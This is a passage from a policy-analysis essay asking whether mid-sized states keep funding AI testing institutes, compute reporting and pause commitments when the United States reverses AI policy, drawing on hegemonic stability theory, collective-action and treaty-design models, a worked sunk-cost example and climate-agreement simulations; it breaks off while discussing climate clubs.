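# When the leading state reverses policy: do smaller partners keep international AI safety commitments?

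## The question and the terms it needs

International AI safety commitments are promises that governments make to one another about the most capable AI systems. Some governments have agreed to test such systems and compare results. Governments could also agree to make developers report the computing power they use, or to stop building more capable systems for a time. Governments held their first summit on the subject in England in November 2023, and their efforts have depended on the United States since then. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes even minimal global AI governance, such as monitoring and information sharing, as a non-starter without the US and its AI companies.

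Suppose a mid-sized state has joined a common effort of this kind. It has set up a testing institute, hired scientists who could have earned more at companies, and shared information with its partners that it would have preferred to keep private. Then a new US president takes office, or the current one changes position, and the United States, the largest member, stops doing what the other members had counted on. Does the smaller state keep funding its institute?

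A coalition can withstand an unreliable leader if the smaller partners usually keep their commitments, but if they usually let those commitments lapse, anyone drafting an AI agreement has to plan for that from the start.

### Reversal, volatility, cost, durability

The leading state is the member whose resources, market or technology a coalition most depends on. The United States has that role in AI and in most of the older agreements worth comparing.

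A policy reversal is a change in a state's declared policy that undoes a commitment or practice its partners had relied on. President Donald Trump made a clear one on 20 January 2025, when he revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which foreign governments had treated as a guide. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) calls the order the presumed blueprint for American AI governance at home and abroad, and notes that Britain and the EU shared its risk-based approach. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed an order on AI testing in late May 2026, then issued a nearly identical text on 2 June. That delay was not a reversal, because no partner had relied on the draft.

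Policy volatility means repeated and hard-to-predict reversals, in either direction, rather than one lasting exit. For example, the order of 2 June 2026, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. The two acts are legally compatible, since the disclaimer covered only one section of the order. But a foreign ministry that had relied on the order to predict US policy would have been wrong within a fortnight. Precedent would not have helped it either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry had relied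 on for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Commerce then withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. A partner can plan and budget for one lasting exit, but under volatility it may close an institute that it needs two months later.

A costly commitment is a promise that requires a state to give up money, trade, secrecy or freedom of action. We learn little about a state's staying power from promises that require no such sacrifice. More than 60 governments signed a statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). They pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A government can honour that pledge without spending anything, so we would learn almost nothing if every signatory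 were still honouring it in 2035.

Durability means that members keep doing what they promised, not only that the agreement still exists on paper. A list of members is a poor measure of this, so the things to count are completed tests, filed reports and refused exports.

### Four outcomes for the partners

After a reversal, the remaining members can respond in one of four ways, or combine them. Each response resembles something else that a careless reader of the record could mistake for it.

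| Outcome | What would count as evidence | What could pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Partners keep performing | Spending, staffing and results hold up after the reversal, on a duty that still costs something | The state would have done the same with no agreement |
| Partners follow the leader out | Withdrawals, repeals or refusals come after the leader's move, and officials or documents connect the two | The same pressure at home moved both governments |
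| Partners stay while the duties hollow out | Membership holds steady while deadlines slip, scope narrows or joint work shrinks | The members have sensibly dropped work that nobody needs |
| Partners regroup without the leader | The remaining members agree new terms and replace the money, staff or access the leader supplied | A declaration with no resources behind it |

Contagion means that one member's exit makes further exits more likely. A sequence of dates is weak evidence of it, though people readily infer it from one. At the Paris summit, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration. Britain gave its own reasons, which the BBC reports as concerns about national security and "global governance". Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) places both steps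 in a general turn towards national advantage in AI. Although this looks like a smaller ally following the leader, the United States did not rename its own institute until June, four months after Britain. The British government was also pursuing a $14 billion plan to expand AI at home, which gave it a motive that did not depend on Trump. A shared cause therefore fits the sequence about as well as contagion does.

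The renaming is also a fair test of what hollowing out would look like. Fuelle and Lang read the new name as a real narrowing, from broad worries about AI's risks to society towards national security. But sixteen months later, the institute was still working on frontier systems. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic lists it among the bodies that together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before launch. The name is therefore weak evidence of hollowing out, and a record of what the institute tested before and after February 2025, including what it stopped testing, would be much better.

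Chatham House expects regrouping ("Global disruption generates new coalitions") and urges middle powers to cooperate, but confirming that regrouping has happened would require a budget line or a second supply of models to test.

The answer also depends on when researchers check. A government can keep paying for two years out of habit or because a contract requires it, and then let the work lapse. A study that stops after the first year will count that government as having kept its commitment.

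### Three kinds of AI coalition

The first kind involves testing frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Government institutes examine these models for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and share their methods and findings. The main example is the Network, a group of government testing bodies that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025. Members have to fund salaries and secure computers, and give up some secrecy.

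They also depend on others for access, because they don't own the models they test. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without giving the British institute access for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had it. Such access is a club good, a benefit that members share and can withhold from outsiders. An institute that is shut out still costs as much to run. After the June directive cut off users in allied countries, a University of Surrey paper advised mid-sized countries to negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

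Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about AI training runs or computing clusters above a set size. The revoked American rule provisionally set the threshold for most models at 10²⁶ operations. The drawbacks of reporting mostly concern secrecy and trade. Companies have to disclose where their largest clusters are and what they train on them, and a coalition would presumably want governments to share some of this information with each other. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a Singapore-based firm that serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. A country that hosts such data centres may lose customers to a neighbour if it requires them to identify themselves and the neighbour does not. The loss could grow if the leading state drops its own rule and also stops requiring identification.

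A pause agreement would stop or cap the development of more capable AI for a time. None is in force. Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause in June 2026, and Chatham House judges the idea unacceptable to the Trump administration. An agreement would limit its members' freedom of action. A smaller state with no frontier developer of its own would give up little at first, but it would lose the chance to catch up and any benefits that better models would have brought.

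A pause is also close to a weakest-link good, a benefit set by the smallest contribution, so one large absentee can cancel everyone else's effort. A partner that keeps pausing after the leader resumes bears the full burden of the pause but gains very little safety. Testing depends less on everyone taking part. A sound test of a dangerous model is still useful after another tester leaves, provided someone can still get access to the model.

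### American reversals on AI, October 2023 to December 2026

Partners have had to adjust to moves towards tighter control as well as away from it.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), which makes developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests.
- January 2025: The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule extends export controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; the Trump administration later declines to enforce it, Mayer Brown note.
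- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Order 14110, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms.
- 11 February 2025: The United States refuses to sign the Paris statement, Semafor reports.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Fuelle and Lang.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary testing, under which developers can give the White House's agencies up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it.
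- 12 June 2026: Commerce issues the export directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both models for all users.
- 26 June 2026: Commerce exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement, for Mythos 5 only, Mayer Brown report.
- 30 June 2026: Commerce lifts the directive, and access to Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
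- 25 September 2026: The White House announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports.
- 16 November 2026: Commerce restricts remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, Tang reports.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and China's President Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury Secretary says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

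The talks with China are not a reversal in the strict sense, because they broke no promise to an ally. They do mark a change of declared stance, since Trump had said, as Berkowitz points out, that the main thing in AI was to beat China. They also fit the same unsteady pattern, with new chip restrictions and a friendly summit in one week. The first 2025 moves loosened American safety policy and the June 2026 moves tightened it, but smaller partners had no say in either change. Trump rescinded the safety order in a batch of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, a figure he gives in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The channel for AI incidents connects only Washington and Beijing.

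### Why the evidence has to come from other fields

AI coalitions are about three years old. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* dates the first summit to 1–2 November 2023, the second, in Seoul, to May 2024, and the third, in Paris, to February 2025. The American presidency has changed hands once in that time. One handover cannot show what partners usually do, and some of its consequences are still unfolding. Climate agreements, trade sanctions and arms control provide decades of cases in which a leading state reversed policy and its partners had to decide whether to keep their commitments.

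Using climate agreements and sanctions as precedents carries two main risks. The more basic one is that the payoffs differ. A country that cuts its carbon emissions does some good whatever the largest emitter does, but a country that keeps to an AI pause while the largest developer races ahead may do almost none. Loyalty to a climate agreement is therefore poor evidence that a country would keep to a pause, though it may be better evidence for commitments on testing. The second risk is that the leading state can punish firms in partner countries that resume trade with a sanctioned state. A partner that maintains sanctions under that threat may be acting out of fear of the leader, whereas an AI coalition would need its members to keep their commitments without the leader.

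The other risk is that the best-known cases are unrepresentative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading states have left 100 agreements, of which ten collapsed publicly, ten survived unexpectedly and 80 faded unnoticed. If historians write only about the first 20, their readers will conclude that partners keep their commitments half the time, when the true figure is one in ten. Histories can also make partners look less reliable than they are, because agreements that continue uneventfully attract few books. Counting every exit from a fixed set of treaties avoids relying on famous cases, but such counts usually record who is still a member, and an agreement can keep all its members even when it no longer has much effect.

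## Theory: when a smaller partner should keep paying

Smaller partners pay for testing institutes and reporting rules one budget at a time. After the leading state reverses policy, a finance minister can ask at each budget whether another year of funding is worth the money. Economists and political scientists have studied versions of this choice since the 1970s, mostly in trade, money and pollution, and their answers conflict.

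### An order that needs a leader

The most pessimistic answer goes back to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. In *The World in Depression 1929–1939* (1973), he argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country took responsibility for the world economy. That meant keeping a market open for goods that nobody else would buy, lending abroad in bad times and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had done this until 1913, but in 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't" (quoted in Eichengreen and DeLong, *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, 2012). Each government then protected its own economy, which left them all worse off.

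Political scientists turned this history into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order needs one dominant state, a hegemon. The paper *Hegemonic stability theory*, which assesses the evidence, quotes Kindleberger's conclusion that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". The reasoning starts from public goods, benefits that nobody can be kept from enjoying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stable order costs 10 a year to maintain and is worth 15 to the leader and 2 to each of ten partners. The leader will pay for it alone. If the leader stops, no partner will spend 10 to gain 2. The ten together would gain 20, but each hopes that somebody else will pay.

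If that is right, partners will not keep burdensome commitments for long after a reversal. Kindleberger's case resembles the AI one because the United States of 1929 had the money to lead and chose not to. An unwilling leader may be harder to replace than a weak one, because it still holds the resources its partners would need. When a leader has grown too weak, those resources have usually moved elsewhere, and another state may be able to use them. *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015) describes how President Franklin Roosevelt refused to offer leadership at the World Economic Conference of 1933, and how a monetary agreement in 1936 came too late to do much good. Regrouping had taken three years, and the United States was a party to the new agreement.

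One depression is thin support for a general law, however, and critics soon attacked the theory's assumptions. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a benevolent version, in which the leader pays for everyone, from a coercive one, in which it makes the others pay. Partners lose a subsidy when a benevolent leader leaves, but some may welcome a coercive leader's departure because it removes a threat. Snidal also showed that both versions assume a public good and rule out collective action by the remaining states. The second assumption comes close to assuming that cooperation will fail without a leader. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a leader's decline, but considered his argument faulty and built a different model to support the conclusion.

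### Why a small group might manage alone

The economist Mancur Olson, whose theory of collective action underlies much of this debate, thought that large groups would rarely provide public goods for themselves, but that small groups were more likely to. When a few governments can watch one another, each knows that if it stops contributing, others may stop too, and this can keep them all contributing.

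Repetition does the work here. Suppose a government can make a one-off gain by cheating, after which cooperation ends for good. If next year counts *d* times as much as this year, honesty pays as long as

one-off gain from cheating < *d* / (1 − *d*) × yearly gain from cooperation.

With *d* at 0.9, the multiplier is 9, so a partnership worth 3 a year to each member can withstand a temptation of up to 27. If the leader's departure cuts the yearly gain to 1, the limit falls to 9. Some partners will then face temptations above the limit, even though they are as patient and honest as before.

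In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) applied this reasoning to governments and pointed out that few of them matter in most negotiations. The economic summits of the time involved seven leaders, and the main organisation of industrialised countries had 24 members. Few governments can test frontier AI models, so testing easily meets Olson's condition. That makes cooperation possible, but the members still need something worth cooperating over once the leader has gone.

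### Institutions that outlive their sponsor

Keohane's larger argument concerned what he called regimes, meaning the rules, procedures and shared expectations that govern a field such as trade. He held that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. It may take a dominant state to build one, but officials then get to know their counterparts, exchange documents and learn what other governments are likely to do, which makes the next agreement easier to reach. Members will often keep a regime they would no longer choose to build, because they have already spent the money and effort and would have to start any replacement from nothing.

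He made the point more precise with a model of business cartels borrowed from the economist Oliver Williamson. In this model, a group can settle at a high or a low level of cooperation. Conditions have to be very good to move it from low to high, but only moderately good to keep it there. A leader's exit could therefore worsen conditions considerably without ending cooperation among the rest.

Keohane also asked why a government would honour a rule that does it more harm than good on the issue at hand. Fear of punishment is only part of the reason. By 1984, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, had used its retaliation provisions only once, to little effect. Keohane thought reputation mattered more, because a government that breaks its word will find it harder to reach later agreements. This gives a mid-sized state a substantial reason to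 keep its commitments if it negotiates with the same partners on trade, defence and energy. The reason is weaker if those partners cannot see who has broken a commitment, or if the leading state's exit has given everyone an excuse.

The history Keohane drew on supports him up to a point. The United States broke the Bretton Woods monetary rules in August 1971, and the organisations at the centre of the monetary and trade systems survived. But he conceded that both systems grew weaker during the 1970s. Governments often hollowed out the trade rules by negotiating "voluntary" limits on a partner's exports, which got round the rules without openly breaking them.

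Keohane expected post-war institutions to decay slowly because they had an unusually dense network of working officials. AI coalitions have less of this support, because testing institutes have had about three years to build their networks. Keohane was also describing a gradual loss of American dominance. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (1984), a companion article, he expected American "egoism" to reduce the country's willingness to invest in leadership, but he did not have in mind a state that stays dominant and changes its position twice in a month.

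### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Because no third party can make a sovereign state keep an environmental treaty, Barrett (1994) argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining. Barrett found that such treaties exist but achieve little more than having no treaty would when many countries share the resource.

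An example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Each of 100 identical countries can spend 10 on cutting pollution. Every country that does so gives each of the 100, including itself, a benefit of 4.

- Two countries acting together each get 8 for a cost of 10, so they will not bother.
- Three countries each get 12 for a cost of 10 and come out 2 ahead. If one leaves, the other two stop, and the leaver drops from 2 to 0. The group of three holds.
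- Four countries each come out 6 ahead. But a country that leaves still gets 12 from the other three and pays nothing, so one of them leaves.

The treaty ends up with three members. If all 100 took part, each would be 390 ahead.

Now suppose the leading state is one of the three members and leaves. The remaining two would each be spending 10 to get 8, so they stop. The treaty was only just worth keeping with three members, which made each of them essential. It can be saved only if a fourth country joins, and in this example one would, because joining raises its net benefit from 0 to 2. But this works only if the countries are interchangeable. A new member of an AI testing coalition can bring money and scientists, but it can't replace the access to American companies that the coalition lost when the United States left.

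Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concluded that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could do both, but strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to divide the problem among separate, linked agreements, each suited to one part of it. The same approach would put AI testing, compute reporting and any pause in separate agreements, so that the leading state's exit from the most fragile one would not automatically end the others.

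### Leaving for a while, at a price

A drafter could also plan for reversals by including an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend a duty without breaking the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asked when governments should want one.

In their model, two countries first bargain over the price a country must pay to suspend its obligations temporarily, and then trade with each other year after year. Each year, domestic firms press their government for protection, and how hard they will press is unpredictable. If the government would gain less from breaking the rules than the price of suspension, it keeps them. If it would gain more and the price is tolerable, it pays, suspends its obligations for that year and then returns to them. It abandons the treaty for good only if both the gain and the price exceed what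 its future cooperation is worth.

The burden of using an escape clause therefore has to be light enough that a member facing severe pressure doesn't quit instead, but heavy enough that members don't use the clause constantly. Trade law offers examples of heavier and lighter burdens. American industries brought 92 cases under the main US escape clause between 1975 and 1990, and 13 won protection. Anti-dumping duties usually burden a government less, and governments worldwide invoked them more than two thousand times in about three decades. Rosendorff and Milner also found that an escape clause makes a treaty easier to conclude, since governments risk less by signing.

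No outside authority has to enforce the penalty for using an escape clause, because a government accepts it to keep its place in the agreement. An institution only has to confirm that the government did so. This is attractive for AI coalitions, which have no enforcer, but Rosendorff and Milner's model assumes two identical countries. The penalty a member will accept depends on how much it values future cooperation, and a leading state may value its partners' contributions very little. It would then accept only a token penalty, which would hardly restrain it. Escape clauses may be more useful for keeping the smaller partners in. They also suit duties that a member can make up later. A government that suspends compute reporting for a year can file the missing reports afterwards. If it suspends a development pause for a year, its developers may build the system the pause was meant to prevent,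 and a later penalty won't undo that. The notice periods in real treaties, which delay an exit, have the same weakness.

### The type of good

Much of the disagreement between these writers arises because they describe different kinds of goods. Kindleberger wrote about a leader that supplied something no smaller state could, while Barrett wrote about polluters who each add a little to a total. In another article, Barrett (1999) considered only problems that resemble the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating although all would do better by cooperating. His examples included tuna fishing and the ozone layer. Only some AI commitments have this structure.

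Take a coalition in which the leading state contributes 5 and each of five partners contributes 1, and let the leader go.

| Type of good | How the benefit arises | What remains of it | What one partner's payment now buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed contributions | Everyone's contributions add up | 5 out of 10 | 1, as before |
| Weakest link | The lowest contribution, relative to what each promised, sets the benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
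| Threshold | Nothing until the total reaches a set level, then everything | All of it if the level is 5 or lower, otherwise nothing | Everything if the partners only just reach the level, otherwise nothing |
| Club good | Members share it and outsiders go without | Whatever the leader did not own | A share of what remains |

When a good depends on the sum of contributions, the leader's exit does not change what a partner's own payment achieves. A partner that paid because the work was worth the money to it still has reason to pay, but one that paid to get the leader to pay does not. For a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution sets the level everyone gets, a partner's only reason to keep paying is the hope that the leader will return.

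Threshold goods can make partners unusually loyal or make cooperation collapse suddenly. If five partners contribute just enough to reach the threshold, each knows that its exit would ruin the effort, so each has a strong reason to stay. But if one does leave, the other four can no longer reach the threshold, so they leave too. This is the clearest route to contagion, and it can happen without imitation or panic.

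Club goods discourage free-riding best, because a member that stops paying loses its share. Keohane's example is the International Energy Agency, where only members can draw oil under the emergency sharing arrangements. A club can hold together after its leader leaves if the remaining members own something worth sharing.

### Where testing, compute reporting and a pause belong

Testing is mainly a summed good, meaning that each institute's findings add to what governments know, regardless of who else is testing. One institute may test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and another whether it can break into computer networks. Duplicate tests add less, so the total grows more slowly as the number of institutes rises, but a second team sometimes catches what the first missed. On this account, a partner should keep testing after the leader leaves.

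Companies can withhold access to their models, as Anthropic reportedly did from the British institute with Mythos 5.1. A partner's decision should therefore depend less on whether the United States belongs to the coalition than on whether companies still give the partner's testers access before release. The case for paying is about as good as before if they do. Otherwise, the institute can study only models that are already public, which is useful but too late to influence their release. Someone must also act on the findings, and developers may listen more carefully to an institute whose government can delay their sales.

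Compute reporting is better treated as a threshold good, at least between countries. Its main international purpose is to make a very large training run hard to hide. Reports covering a tenth of the world's big clusters would hardly help with that, since a developer could use the other nine-tenths. Nobody knows exactly how much coverage is enough. If reports had to cover 80 per cent of relevant computing power and the leading state held 60 per cent, its partners could not reach the threshold alone. They might reach it if the purpose were only to watch a few regions where evasion was likely. Reporting also has some of the fragility of a weakest-link good, because a country that reports risks losing customers to a neighbour that does not.

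The threshold matters for the reporting that a state does for others, which is also the part of the duty most at risk after a reversal. Reporting could arguably be called a summed good instead, because a government learns about its own territory from its own reports, whatever its neighbours do, and may want that information for tax, energy planning or security. But a state with those motives would require the reports even without an agreement.

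A pause is a weakest-link good among the states able to build frontier models. Other states hardly affect the result, so the relevant group is small, and Olson's argument about small groups gives some hope of starting a pause. It gives very little hope of continuing one without the leader. A partial pause could still slow the field, because developers learn from one another and fewer of them would be publishing, which would make it partly a summed good. A pause could also work without a state that was several years behind, for roughly as long as the gap lasted. Neither point helps much when the absent state is the one with the strongest developers.

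### A worked example: fast and slow reversals

The type of good determines what a partner gains in a given year, but the partner must also guess how long that year's conditions will last. Joining a coalition costs money that a government can't get back, and such sunk costs make people slow to enter and slow to leave. The economist Avinash Dixit gave the standard account of this effect in 1989, for firms deciding whether to invest.

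Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, had already used the idea to explain why foreign firms that entered the American market when the dollar was strong might stay after it fell. In their model, entering a market costs more than remaining in it, so a firm enters at a higher exchange rate than the one at which it leaves. Between the two rates, firms already in the market stay and others don't enter, so predicting a firm's behaviour requires knowing its history.

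The same reasoning works for a coalition. In this example, a member gains 4 in each year the leader is in the coalition and loses 2 in each year the leader is out. A non-member gets 0. A partner loses 15 each time it joins or rejoins, and gains and losses next year count 0.9 as much as they do this year. Each year the partner sees whether the leader is in, then decides whether to be a member. *P* is the value of membership when the leader is in, and *A* is its value when the leader is out, both counting all future years.

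**Fast reversals.** Let the leader switch with probability 0.5 each year. A member that always stays has

*P* = 4 + 0.9 × (0.5*P* + 0.5*A*)

*A* = −2 + 0.9 × (0.5*P* + 0.5*A*)

The average of the two values, *m*, satisfies *m* = 1 + 0.9*m*, so *m* is 10. Then *P* = 4 + 9 = 13 and *A* = −2 + 9 = 7. A member that left would have to pay 15 to regain something worth at most 13, so it would never return, and leaving is worth 0. Staying is worth 7 even when the leader is out, so the member stays. A newcomer would not join even when the leader is in, because it would have to pay 15 for something worth 13.

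**Slow reversals.** Now let the leader switch with probability 0.1. For a member that always stays,

*P* = 4 + 0.9 × (0.9*P* + 0.1*A*)

*A* = −2 + 0.9 × (0.9*A* + 0.1*P*)

which gives *P* of about 20.7 and *A* of about −0.7. The alternative is to leave when the leader does and rejoin when it returns. Writing *L* for the value of being outside while the leader is absent,

*P* = 4 + 0.9 × (0.9*P* + 0.1*L*)

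*L* = 0 + 0.9 × (0.9*L* + 0.1 × (*P* − 15))

Here *P* is about 22.8 and *L* about 3.7. When the leader is absent, a member leaves because −0.7 is less than 3.7. A newcomer joins if the leader is participating, since 22.8 is greater than 15.

Comparing the cost and benefit of staying one more year shows why the member leaves in the slow case. Staying costs 2. It saves the member the rejoining fee if the leader comes back next year, but that is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 × 15, or 1.35.

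The leader is present half the time in both cases, so a partner that knew only its average record could not tell the cases apart. Fast reversals keep existing members in and deter new ones, while slow reversals do the opposite. The two cases don't show what happens at speeds in between.

| Yearly chance of a switch | Average length of a spell | Member, leader out: staying against leaving | Newcomer, leader in: value against the cost of 15 |
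|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 7 against 0: stays | 13: does not join |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 4.5 against 0.3: stays | 15.5: joins |
| 0.1 | 10 years | −0.7 against 3.7: leaves | 22.8: joins |

With these numbers, members stay and newcomers join whenever the yearly chance of a switch is between about 0.15 and 0.28, which means an average of roughly three and a half to seven years between switches. A four-year American presidential term falls within that range, but this is a coincidence, because the range depends on the payoffs.

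Work on firms agrees with the slow case. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which allows for firms that forecast sensibly, proves mathematically that more persistent shocks make "well-entrenched firms" more likely to exit. Baldwin and Krugman instead assume that each period's exchange rate is independent of the last, which corresponds to the fast case here.

For AI coalitions, the example suggests that quick reversals, such as the June 2026 export directive, give a government little reason to close an existing institute but more reason not to found one. A coalition whose leading state often reverses policy could look healthy for years because no members leave, while governments that might have joined decide not to contribute.

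### What could overturn the result

The example treats each partner as if it were alone with the leader, but in practice a member's losses depend on which other partners stay. Suppose a member loses 2 when the leader is absent and the other partners stay, but 5 if they leave too. With fast reversals, the member should still stay if it expects the others to stay. If it expects them to leave, the average year of membership is worth −0.5, and it should leave too. Either expectation would come true if the members shared it, so the same coalition could hold or collapse depending on what its members believed about one another. Computer simulations can model many such partners at once.

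Partners can also help each other stay. In the slow case, a member would stay if its yearly loss fell below 1.35. The others could get it there by covering about a third of the loss, perhaps by sharing secure computers or dividing up the tests. This would take much less than replacing everything the leader supplied.

Pressure from the leading state could make partners leave or stay. In the fast case, a penalty of about 1.3 a year on governments that carried on without Washington would be enough to drive members out. Washington could instead punish governments that left or reward those that stayed, and so hold together a coalition that would otherwise have dissolved. Lisa Martin's theory of sanctions cooperation is largely about how a leading state wins over reluctant partners in this way. Partners who stay because of pressure may leave as soon as it stops.

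Domestic politics could matter more than either. A government that weights next year at 0.9 is patient. If ministers expect to lose office soon and weight next year at only 0.5, staying in the fast case is worth −1, so they leave. A recession or a scandal could also double the yearly loss of 2 without any change in Washington. Rosendorff and Milner's escape clauses are meant to absorb such shocks. In the slow case, a partner would rather suspend its duties than leave if suspension carried a penalty below 1.35 a year and it could return without incurring the 15 again.

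A government can also arrange such a suspension for itself. It can keep the institute's name, its director and a few staff, cut the rest and tell its partners that nothing has changed. If this costs 0.5 a year and the institute can return to full strength cheaply, it is better than either paying in full or leaving, in both the fast and the slow case. The assumption of a cheap return is weak, because experienced testers who have left for companies may not come back at a public salary.

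## Simulations and survey experiments on climate agreements

The United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol under President George W. Bush in 2001, and announced its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement under President Trump in 2017 and again in January 2025. Researchers responded with computer models and survey experiments, which let them change one thing, such as American membership, and hold the rest constant. Several published before the partners had reacted, so we can now compare their expectations with what the partners did.

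Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and submits a new one every five years. The agreement legally binds countries only to make pledges and report on them, not to keep them. A government that loses interest therefore has little reason to leave, because it can stay and promise less.

### Countries that copy one another

Sælen, Hovi and colleagues (2020), in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate actors follow set rules and react to one another. It has 162 actors, with the EU counted as one. In simplified form, each actor sets its pledge like this:

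pledge = own willingness + reciprocity × (others' promises × their credibility + others' past cuts) / 2

A country's own willingness is the emissions cut it would make regardless of what others do, which the researchers estimated from its first Paris pledge. Reciprocity is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a country that sees the others cut one percentage point more will cut half a point more itself. Every country's credibility starts at zero and rises as reviewers confirm that it has kept its pledges.

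A calculation with invented numbers shows why reciprocity matters so much. Suppose every country would cut 5 points per period on its own, all countries trust one another fully, and the United States makes up 14 per cent of the total. If the United States cuts like the rest, every pledge settles at 5 / (1 − *r*), where *r* is reciprocity. If it permanently cuts nothing, the others settle at 5 / (1 − 0.86*r*). When *r* is 0, the others cut 5 points either way. When *r* is 0.5, their cuts fall from 10 points to 8.8, and when it is 0.9, they fall from 50 to 22. The last drop is so large because the partners respond to one another's smaller cuts as well as to the United States' failure to cut.

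Sælen and colleagues used their full model to compare what happens if the United States never leaves, returns after one presidential term (delaying its emissions cuts by four years), or returns after two (delaying them by ten). They ran 1,054,152 combinations of reciprocity, compliance, trust and initial ambition, and counted how many kept the world within its emissions budget for 2°C of warming.

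| American absence | Successful runs if pledges can never weaken | Successful runs if they can | Lowest average reciprocity in any successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64% | 0.47% | 0.2 |
| One term | 0.33% | 0.23% | 0.3 |
| Two terms | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.5 |

Nobody knows which combinations are realistic, so these percentages can't be read as probabilities. In *Four more years of Donald Trump could delay global emissions cuts* (Gabbatiss, Carbon Brief, 2020), Sælen says the runs should be treated as "scenarios, not predictions". When the researchers set everything to middling values, emissions rose all century and the American absence made little difference. When they set reciprocity very high, the ten-year American absence postponed zero global emissions by about ten years, but at lower settings it postponed them by much less. An agreement whose members respond strongly to one another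 therefore achieves more but is also set back more when a large member leaves.

The damage builds slowly because pledges take five to ten years to turn into cuts. In the more optimistic scenarios, the effect on other countries' emissions takes about 20 years to overtake the effect on America's own. No partner leaves the agreement in this model, but partners promise less than they otherwise would have, which hollows out the agreement.

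However, the researchers assumed the direction of this result. They excluded negative reciprocity, in which a country does more because others do less, so the model could not have shown partners making up for the United States. The political scientist Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen told Gabbatiss that the model also leaves out domestic politics, which she thinks matters at least as much as what other countries do. The United States also left, returned and left again, which differs from a single absence or two in a row. In the model, a returning United States regains trust by the same rule as any other country, but real governments may be warier the second time.

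### Clubs with the United States as leader, follower or outsider

*The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, simulated 141 actors that each decide whether to join a club whose members spend at least 1 per cent of GDP on cutting emissions. In the model, the benefits would be three times the costs if every country joined. Some actors are leaders, which start a club out of conviction and leave only if it makes them worse off. Followers join if they at least break even, and outsiders never join.

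The researchers simulated the United States as a leader, a follower and an outsider. Its change from leader to follower did the most harm. When the only inducement to join was better access to members' markets, its change from follower to outsider lowered the covered share of global emissions by an average of 5 percentage points. This is less than the American share of emissions, 14%, because in many scenarios the United States did not join even as a follower.

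In a few cases, coverage fell much more than the average, by up to about 60 points. When market access was very valuable, Brazil, South Africa, India and China could build a club that included every country if the United States was willing to follow. Without the United States, no other country joined the four founders. Market access is worth more when the members' economies are larger, so losing one huge economy can make membership unprofitable for the next country, and that country's absence then deters another.

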